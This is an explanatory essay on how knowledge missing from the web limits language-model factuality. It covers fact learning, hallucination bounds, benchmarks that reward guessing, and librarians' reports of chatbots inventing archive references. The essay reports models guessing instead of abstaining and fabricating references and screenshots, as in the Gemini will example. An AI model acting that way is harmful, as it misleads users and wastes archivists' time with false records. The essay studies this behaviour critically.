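# Knowledge that never reaches the web and the limits it places on language model factuality

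## What the web leaves out and how a language model learns facts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build one by collecting an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions fit that writing well. Much of the writing comes from the web. Common Crawl, one of the largest public collections of training text, holds more than 300 billion web pages spanning 18 years, according to *Holes in the web*, an Aeon essay on the knowledge such collections miss.

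Much of what people know never reaches the web. It stays in paper files, subscription databases, company records, conversations, and skills that people have but can't explain. What do language models get wrong because of these gaps? And does a person who can visit an archive, open a licensed database or ask a practitioner have a lasting advantage in checking what a model states, or only until someone scans the archive?

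A language model can hallucinate, or present a plausible but false statement as fact, for three reasons. The fact may never have been available to the model, or it may have been available but rare. The model may also lack the fact and have learned in training to guess when it should say "I don't know". The resulting errors look the same to a reader, but digitising more archives would fix only those caused by unavailable facts.

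### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. When the training text includes "The capital of Hungary is Budapest", the model assigns a probability to every possible word after "The capital of Hungary is", and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make "Budapest" slightly more probable there. Parametric knowledge is what the finished model can state from these parameters, without looking anything up.

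Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this process step by step. To get facts that no model could have seen before, they had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, and added the passages as training continued. Each passage appeared ten times in identical wording in one condition, ten times in different paraphrases in another, and only once in a third. They used 1,800 fill-in-the-blank tests to measure how probable the right answer had become.

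Each exposure immediately raised that probability, which then fell as the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues found that the remaining share of the gain fell by roughly *a* · log(*t*₂/*t*₁) between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ after the last exposure, where *a* is a constant and a step is one update of the model's parameters. The share therefore falls about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A model learns a fact when repeated exposures raise the probability by more than it falls between them.

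Wording mattered, but less than summaries usually suggest. Identical repetition produced larger immediate gains that faded faster, with *a* at 0.25 for repeated text and 0.21 for paraphrases on word-for-word tests of the mid-training model with 7 billion parameters. By the end of the measurement, the two were about level. A passage shown only once produced the largest gain per exposure, because the first exposure has the most effect, but no later exposures reinforced it. The stronger evidence for variety comes from earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, cited by Chang and colleagues, which showed that a fact must appear in diverse forms during training before a model can reliably produce it.

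Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from this fading. If a fact reappears in training only after the gain from its last appearance has vanished, the gains never add up, however long training continues. The threshold is best treated as a hypothesis, because they extrapolated it from lines fitted to results from small models and expect its true value to vary with the type of fact. Their larger model gained more from each exposure than their smaller one, which had 1 billion parameters.

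Later work describes learning as a curve with no single moment of acquisition. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) set out a method for drawing that curve: train several models on about five billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Wikipedia, count how often each fact occurs, and plot recall against the count. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a formula to models in actual use. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to topics with fewer than 50, and an automated checker looked up some 8,900 answers in Google Scholar, Google Books and other online indexes of publications. The quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed

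quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ constants fitted to the data. Size and topic alone explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. In a straight-line version of the fit, a tenfold larger literature went with a gain of about 0.08 in quality, and a tenfold larger model, within Meta's Llama family, with a gain of about 0.22. The count of publications is a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text, and an imperfect one, because a bigger literature also contains more separate facts to learn.

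The pattern is similar for individual papers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the accuracy of 100 generated references with the papers' citation counts. Among the references that scored above zero, citation counts explained 56% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at roughly a thousand citations, where the model was in effect reproducing memorized text.

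### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means giving a model documents or search results to read when it answers. Software turns the user's question into a search, pulls matching passages from an index, and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. The model can then answer from the passages even if its weights don't contain the fact. Smith and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that knowledge stored in a model's weights was reliable only for popular subjects and that less familiar ones needed retrieval.

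A model does not always follow the text in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested this with prompts that contradict a memorised fact, such as one giving London as the capital of Poland. Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country and the substituted city were more common. Models should therefore be more likely to follow a retrieved document on obscure facts, since their weights contain little that conflicts with it.

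A search can return only what somebody has indexed and allowed the software to read. If the answer is in a ledger in a basement, the search will return the closest available text, perhaps a local historian's article that quotes the ledger. Such second-hand coverage is sometimes good enough. When it lacks the detail in question, retrieval doesn't help, and the model either declines to answer or relies on what it learned in training.

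### Five kinds of missing knowledge

Some knowledge exists only on paper, such as the minutes of a village council from 1931, kept in a box at the county record office. Archives have scanned part of their holdings, but a scan is an image, and nobody can search the words in it until a person or a program transcribes them.

Other knowledge is already digital but sits behind a paywall or licence, like the technical standard that an electrician has to buy before wiring a house. A developer can buy a licence to use this material, and much of its content may already appear in free summaries or in works that cite it.

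Private files are harder to reach because their owners do not sell them. A hospital may keep internal reports on medication mix-ups, for example, and a garage may keep a log of which repairs failed. The owner can already connect a model to these records, which would help the owner's staff but would not make the information available to other people's models.

People also pass on some knowledge only in speech. Aeon's essay describes the Neeruganti, a community that for centuries managed the linked lakes of Bengaluru in southern India, controlling the flow of water and advising farmers which crops suited the year's rain. People now restoring the lakes consult Neeruganti elders because the community's local knowledge is not written down.

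Finally, some knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person can use it but has not put it into words, and perhaps cannot. For example, a cook may know by feel when dough has been kneaded enough.

These categories overlap. The hospital's reports may be on paper, and an elder's advice about water surely rests on some judgement that the elder could not spell out. Sorting the knowledge is still useful because the remedies differ. Paper has to be scanned and transcribed, licensed material has to be paid for, private files need permission, and speech needs someone with a recorder and the speaker's trust. It is not obvious what the remedy for tacit knowledge would be.

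### Facts that are public but rarely mentioned

People often blame gaps in what the web covers for model errors about facts that are on public web pages. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't reliably recall. They tested 13 models, without search tools, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, which varied in phrasing and asked both for the club given the band and for the band given the club.

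OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to reason at length before answering. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as large a share of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages (94.5%) as from the most-visited fifth (99.5%). However, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

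These results seem to contradict the learnability threshold, under which rare facts never get into the weights. Model size probably explains part of the difference, since storage improved steeply with size in the same experiment. The choice of Wikipedia also matters. Developers favour it as training text, so even its least-visited pages get more exposure in training than a fact that appears once on a parish website. The experiment does show that a wrong answer about something obscure is poor evidence that the fact was missing from the web. A web search is a better test. If it finds the answer, the model was wrong because the fact was rare, because it failed to recall the fact, or because it guessed.

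### Tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He stated it most famously in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He had made the argument four years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps her balance through a pattern of small muscular movements, and she may not know what they are or may be wrong about them. She relies on these movements while attending to the ride, and would wobble if she gave them her full attention. Polanyi found the same structure in recognising a face and in medicine, where a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

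He agreed that scientists can film a cyclist and write down what the muscles do. But the cyclist knew how to ride before they did so, and a learner who has the written list must still discover the knack of combining the movements.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a true proposition and then obeying it. In his example, a good chess player teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position. A further maxim about when to use the others would not solve the problem, because he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist of knowing a set of truths about it. He still held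 that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) argued that whether tacit knowledge can be written down depends on the kind, and he distinguished relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that others need to be told. Collins's standard example is the TEA laser, an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram stood its capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which gave it the low inductance (resistance to a sudden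 change in current) that the device needed. Builders could follow the habit without understanding the reason. The explanation became widely understood and entered the written record only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living in that community. Examples are the rules of a language and the sense of what other road users expect that lets a cyclist ride through traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, while collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that this is not a prophecy. As with Ryle's chess player, a complete written account of balancing would let a model answer questions about balance correctly but would not teach anybody to ride.

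Collins has since applied the scheme to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), which returns to a survey in which he sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the field's standard detectors. One of them remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all set it aside. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the style and the anti-relativity theme struck them as those of a crank. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire such judgement mainly by talking to one another in small groups, where models are not present. They concede that the statistics of published text might lead a model to similar verdicts, but doubt physicists would trust verdicts reached that way. Their point about relational knowledge is more durable. Any piece of it can be written down, as the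 laser trick was, but working scientists keep producing more, so at any moment some of it is still unwritten.

There is also evidence that a model can extract tacit knowledge that people have been unable to state. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of mathematics tutoring in which a pupil makes a mistake and both a novice and an expert tutor reply. From these the model wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Novices who trained with those steps came closer to expert performance than novices who trained with guidance that researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Their advantage was mostly in how they spoke to the pupil. GPT-4o also scored the replies, which is a reason for caution, although experienced tutors rated a sample for comparison. The model needed the written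 record of the skill that tutoring by text chat produces, and a skill such as kneading dough produces no such record.

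## Why a model guesses when it does not know a fact

A model that does not know a fact can abstain, which means answering "I don't know", so that the reader can look elsewhere. Models often guess instead. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a member of their team, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

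In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace a model's guesses to both stages of its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and predicting well itself pushes it towards plausible falsehoods. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. They could teach it to abstain when it does not know, but the tests they use to compare assistants give more points for guessing than for admitting ignorance.

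### Arbitrary facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) began the argument about pretraining by proving a minimum rate of false statements about arbitrary facts, which are facts that no one could work out from patterns in the training text. Birthdays are arbitrary, and so is the catalogue number that an archive assigns to a box. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

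Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about things that follow a rule, so these mistakes have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because models process text in fragments of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

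Predicting text well can lead a language model to make false statements about arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor has to give them some probability, including ones it has never seen. This is harmless when a program is suggesting the next word to someone typing. But a language model writes by sampling from the same probabilities, and a sentence it makes up about who ate what and where will almost certainly be false.

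### Estimating what a sample has missed

Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next fact drawn from a source is one not yet seen. This is how much probability a model should place on facts it has not seen. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The method uses singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the sample.

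Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of fact, drawn independently from some source, and 150 of the facts appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement gives a fact not yet seen, is 150/1,000, or about 15%. If we set aside one of the 1,000 statements at random, its fact is missing from the other 999 only if it appears exactly once in the text, and the chance of that is 150 in 1,000. The next statement drawn from the source has nearly the same chance of giving a new fact.

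Kalai and Vempala doubt that singletons disappear from a collection as large as the web. In many kinds of data, a steady share of items appears only once, however large the sample grows. They suggest public meeting notes as a source of facts that no other page repeats. Court decisions that no later writer discusses would be another source.

### The lower bound

For a model trained on *n* documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest result is that, with at least 99% probability,

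hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to generated text. They call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in the source, on average, with that same probability. Miscalibration is 0 when this holds exactly and can be as high as 1.

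If the missing mass is 15%, a calibrated model has to place about 15% of its probability on statements it has not seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of the 15% goes to falsehoods. With a billion training documents, the last term of the bound is only about 0.0002. If there are also billions of possible falsehoods for every fact, a singleton rate of 15% and a miscalibration of 5% give a hallucination rate of at least about 10%.

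Kalai and Vempala derive this result for a simplified world in which each document contains at most one fact, all of the training text is true, the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and the model writes without a question to answer. Relaxing these conditions should mostly produce more errors, since real training text contains falsehoods and real users ask odd questions. The result depends most on the assumption of regularity, which in its strict form means that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for a person who orders the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. The bound is therefore weaker for facts that follow even a loose pattern.

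Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to models that can abstain. They also made it usable for facts with few possible wrong answers. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the third term of the original bound comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and wipes out the rest. Their replacement is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

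where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ is miscalibration measured at a single probability threshold. With a billion birthday statements, 15% of them about people who appear only once, the two middle terms take off about one percentage point. The model is then wrong at least 14% of the time, less δ.

The proof relates generating answers to a yes-or-no test of whether an answer is true. The test mixes equal numbers of true answers and random false ones, and a model counts as accepting an answer if it assigns that answer a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test, with corrections for calibration and for the number of possible answers. On facts with no pattern to learn, the model can do little better than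 chance. Its error rate is then close to one half, so nearly everything it states about such facts is false.

A developer can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would be useless at predicting text. Pretraining does not lead to such a program because it rewards accurate prediction. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it favours, scaling down those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training already makes that kind of adjustment. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training, which fits this account.

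The bound also covers less than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. Publishers, libraries and authors list most articles and books many times, which leaves few references as singletons. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason that models must invent references, although models are notorious for doing so. They suggest that a model may have too few parameters to store every title along with everything else. That would fit Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models in the same family gave better references.

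### Facts with no chance of appearing in the text

The missing mass measures only what a sample has missed from its own source, not everything a model does not know. The village council minutes in the county record office cannot appear in web text, so they have zero probability in the distribution that the training text comes from. However many such facts the record office holds, the 1,000 statements in the example above still include 150 singletons, and the estimate is still 15%.

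Kalai and Vempala's definitions have the same limit. In their basic setup, a fact is a statement with a non-zero probability of appearing in the source, and every other statement is a hallucination. By this definition, a model that happened to state correctly what the council decided in 1931 would be hallucinating. They correctly point out that they could define facts more broadly without changing the theorem, but the singleton rate would still count only facts that somebody had written into the source.

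The 2025 version also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. It fails completely for a historian who asks only about the unscanned minutes. Suppose she asks for the day and month of 100 events recorded only in the minutes, and the model always answers. If it has no information about the dates, it will be right about once in 365 tries, so she should expect fewer than one correct date on average, whatever the singleton rate of the training text.

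The singleton rate therefore gives no useful estimate of how often a model will be wrong about knowledge that was never available. That error rate depends almost entirely on whether the model abstains. A low singleton rate is not reassuring either, because a developer could bring it close to zero by training on narrow, repetitive text that adds no information about the minutes.

Putting the minutes online could even raise the singleton rate, and with it the bound on false statements, because most of the facts in them would appear only once in the training text. Chang and colleagues' work on fading also suggests that small models, at least, retain little from a single exposure. Digitisation probably helps more through retrieval than through the weights, unless other pages later repeat what the archive holds.

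### Testing the role of calibration

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in models small enough to control. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from only the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record gave an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by varying how often records were repeated, and the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate without violating the bound.

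They then further trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer false statements. In a second test, on the smallest T5 model, they held the singleton rate at about 28% and deliberately made calibration worse by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each late in training. False statements fell by roughly 40%. Miao and Kearns think the repetition moved probability away from uncertain biographies, where the model made things up, and onto those it had learned with confidence.

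With repetition, the model's error rate on direct questions levelled off, whereas under ordinary training it kept falling. The method also did not transfer between model designs. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chat models, and repeating biographies early in training reduced it by only 8–10%. All four models are very small by current standards, and the biographies followed templates. The experiment is good evidence that singletons and calibration affect hallucination in the direction the theorem predicts, but it only weakly supports any particular training method.

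If worse calibration can reduce hallucination, could a developer get rid of hallucination by abandoning calibration altogether? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this would not be enough. They use the word innovation for a model's tendency to produce statements outside its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are scarce and that nothing marks out the unseen ones, a model that innovates at all almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ (here just a chosen margin of error),

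hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − *K*/(δ*U*))

where *K* is the largest number of facts the source could contain and *U* is the number of unseen statements. If there are a million unseen statements for every possible fact, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of what the model innovates is false. A model that spreads its probability widely over unseen statements mostly hits falsehoods, because there are so many of them. One that bets heavily on a few has no basis for picking the true ones.

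Miscalibration improves accuracy only if it moves probability back onto statements from the training text, as Miao and Kearns did by repeating biographies. This corrects a natural reading of the earlier theorem, that any loss of calibration would improve accuracy somewhat. Das and Srivastava also prove a bound that does not depend on the size of the training text, without needing the stronger of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions. Under the weaker set, Kalai and Vempala's own bound loosened as the training text grew, which left some hope that a large enough collection would eliminate hallucination.

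Their result uses the same narrow meaning of "fact", however. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Their experiment shows how this standard differs from truth. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked human and machine judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that judges rejected closely followed the share that were new, but a text can pass as a review without being true of any product.

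Das and Srivastava add that feedback might break the link between producing new statements and producing false ones, because people can check a model's statements and retrain it to make fewer false ones while it still produces new ones. Developers supply that feedback during post-training.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined the scoring of ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

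When a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a wrong guess scores no worse than an abstention. A model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a person's birthday correctly scores 1/365 of a point on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses ranks higher than one that abstains when unsure, so a developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to build the model that guesses. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because when a search finds nothing, the model still scores better on average by guessing than by reporting that the search failed.

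Students are also tempted to guess, and some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks do the same and state the rule in their instructions, including a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of 67%.) A guess that is 50% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model scores higher on average by abstaining. At 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same expected score, and at 90% an answer earns 0.6 points on average. With a threshold of zero, wrong answers lose no points, as in ordinary scoring.

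Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because the right amount of caution depends on it. A model suited to a pub quiz will do badly under rules suited to a pharmacy, and no model can be best at both if it isn't told which rules apply. They also want the penalty in the main benchmarks, because they expect the existing separate hallucination tests to have little effect while most well-known rankings reward guessing.

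This half of their case is an argument about incentives. They do not report training one model under the old scoring and another under the new to see which guesses less. Developers also do not have to train a model by the scoring rules of the benchmarks later used to evaluate it. Kalai and Vempala had earlier written that post-training reduces hallucination, and it surely can, but the comparison between current models suggests that the result depends heavily on how each developer does it.

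### Measuring guessing apart from ignorance

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience with a penalty much like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities.

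The firm reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, which shows how much the model can recall. It also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate shows how often the model guesses when it can't recall the answer. The table gives the rates from October and November 2026. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

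| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Share guessed, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The figures come from three Artificial Analysis sources: *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for OpenAI, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for Claude, and the benchmark's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, for Google. The difference in settings matters little for Argon, since "high" is the most effort it offers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

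The models that guess least are not the ones that know most. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus gave about 65 correct and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 59 correct and 5 wrong for Carbon. Carbon scored higher despite knowing less because it usually declined to answer when it did not know.

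How often models guess can also change a lot while how much they know barely changes. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with only a modest rise in accuracy. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described a Google model that was well ahead of its rivals in accuracy but still had a high hallucination rate. The rate for OpenAI's models has since risen from 51% to 59%, but Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October, which makes it harder to judge whether the models have become worse.

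A model can have a high hallucination rate on this measure even if most of its answers are true. A model that got 95 out of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a rate of 100%. Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis must have measured something different to arrive at 51%.

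AA-Omniscience does not show whether a model lacked an answer because the fact was missing from its training text, appeared there too rarely to be learned, or was learned but hard to recall.

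## Invented archival references and errors about the past

The cause of a model's error is easier to identify in an archive than in a benchmark, because an archivist often knows that a document has never been online. Since late 2025, archivists and librarians have described readers asking for documents that a chatbot cited but nobody can find.

The best-known warning came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva. It holds about 18,000 linear metres of written records dating back to 1863. Anyone can browse the inventories online, but readers need an appointment to see the general files. The ICRC is digitising its public collections over two years from January 2026.

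The ICRC published its *Important notice* in December 2025 (Library Learning Space, 2026), warning that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano's article for Scientific American, gives two examples: the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

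The ICRC also assured readers that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. LLRX's *The Librarian as a Trusted (Human) Assistant* (2025) took this as a sign that some readers trust chatbots more than librarians. That is plausible, although the ICRC did not mention any complaints about withheld information. Its warning goes too far in saying that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Artificial Analysis found that some models now decline most of the questions they can't answer.

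Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Some of these questions cite published works or unique historical documents that do not exist. The 15% also includes questions whose citations are real, so it is not a rate of invented references. In 2026 the library wrote that the number of such emails was increasing.

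McQuirter's *AI for Archival Research?* (May 2026) describes a sharp rise in chatbot-assisted requests at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, where he is the reference archivist. Chatbots were listing items that do not exist, as well as new acquisitions that staff had not yet processed. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University recalled that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that anything a reader cited existed somewhere. She finds the fakes harder to spot as chatbots improve. In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa found that library workers described a shift towards verification and repair, but the evidence was 19 Reddit comments.

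None of these reports includes a count of invented references. The nearest measurement is in *INDRA*, by Akselrad and Proctor (2026), who work with internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco, chemical and oil companies to release. The largest collection, at the University of California, San Francisco, has some 150 million pages, which people can read online but general chatbots cannot open. Akselrad and Proctor asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about these archives without giving it any documents. They found quotations they could not verify in 65% of its responses, and no response gave a document number that led to a document. They were testing the model against their own research tool, so they had an interest in the result.

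### The form of a reference without the contents of the box

Archives put descriptions of records online much faster than the records themselves. The UK's online catalogue has more than 37 million descriptions of records in the national collection and over 3,500 other archives, according to The National Archives' *Addressing offensive terminology in our catalogue* (2026). Historians add more text about records whenever they cite an archival document in a footnote. A model's training data can therefore include a great deal of writing about records but not the records themselves.

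*Known by the Company it Keeps* (Oard, 2023) describes a filing system that shows how regular such references can be. From 1963 to 1973 the US State Department labelled its paper files with a subject code, a country and a topic number. POL stands for political affairs, 15-1 for the executive branch and 27-12 for war crimes. A typical folder label reads "POL 6 BRAZ 01/01/1967". Labels like this are the only information a reader has about documents in these boxes that nobody has scanned.

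A model trained on such labels and footnotes will learn the pattern, because it recurs thousands of times, but few of the individual references, because most appear once or twice if at all. It will learn nothing about a document that nobody has scanned, quoted or described. If a user asks for American reports on political prisoners in Brazil in 1969, the model can put together a reference with a suitable subject code, the right country and a believable date. But it can't infer from the pattern whether a folder with that label exists, and the folder's contents were never in its training data. Its training may encourage it to guess instead of abstaining, and the guess will look just like a real reference.

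The libraries did not trace any invented reference back to training text, so this explanation is inferred from how models learn, but it fits the errors models make when citing published work. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), models working without web search usually gave the right journal and year when a reference could be verified. They also tended to name the first author correctly and invent the other authors. Accuracy ranged from 10.2% for the worst model to 98.4% for the best. Even the best model is unlikely to be as accurate about the contents of an archive box, which few web pages mention.

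*My 'methodology' was a series of errors*, in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, describes how Google's Gemini gave a family historian a mix of real and invented records. According to Gemini, an index listed wills for three men named Beaton from the same Dorset village. She found two of the wills in the National Archives' catalogue but not the third, that of Francis Beaton, supposedly from 1652. The missing will was believable because one of the real ones mentioned a son called Francis. When she asked for help finding it, Gemini gave her four different reference numbers, all within a real series of wills. The magazine reported that Gemini had generated false records and fake screenshots of the archive's website.

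### Proving that a record does not exist

A librarian can usually disprove a fake reference to a published article. Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes a librarian named Waite, whose colleague could not locate two references from a medical paper. Waite opened the cited journal issues and found different articles there. She then searched for the rest of the paper's references and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist. Her check works because a journal issue has fixed contents and many libraries have identical copies.

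A document's absence from a catalogue is weak evidence that it is fictional. Falls told Vergano that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". An archival document may have only one copy, and no complete list of such documents exists. Oard cites a 2019 count in which only 25% of the 314 collections in the Smithsonian's National Anthropological Archives had an online finding aid, a guide to a collection's contents and arrangement. Even a good guide may describe whole folders or boxes without listing the documents in them. The unprocessed acquisitions that McQuirter mentions are real, but readers can't request them yet. The ICRC adds that a search for a genuine document can fail because the citation is incomplete or another institution holds the document.

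A librarian can work out where a document would be if it were real. Marcyk told WKAR that she can't definitively prove that an item doesn't exist, but she can tell a reader where she would expect to find it and that it isn't there. For an archival reference, the natural first step is to look up the number in the catalogue and compare the entry with the chatbot's description. If the number belongs to something unrelated, the chatbot probably invented the connection. If the number is missing, the ICRC suggests checking published scholarship that cites ICRC files and the administrative history of the reference, which could show that an office once renumbered its files. After these checks, someone has to order the box and read the documents in it.

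It can take weeks to check an archival reference that a chatbot produced in a few seconds. At the US National Archives, a box takes several hours to reach the reading room, according to Oard, and can easily take hours to examine. Suppose a chatbot describes a memo in the State Department's political files on Brazil but gives no box number. Brown University has had part of the contents of 52 of those boxes scanned. At three hours a box, reading all 52 would take 156 hours, or about four working weeks, and the memo could still be misfiled somewhere else.

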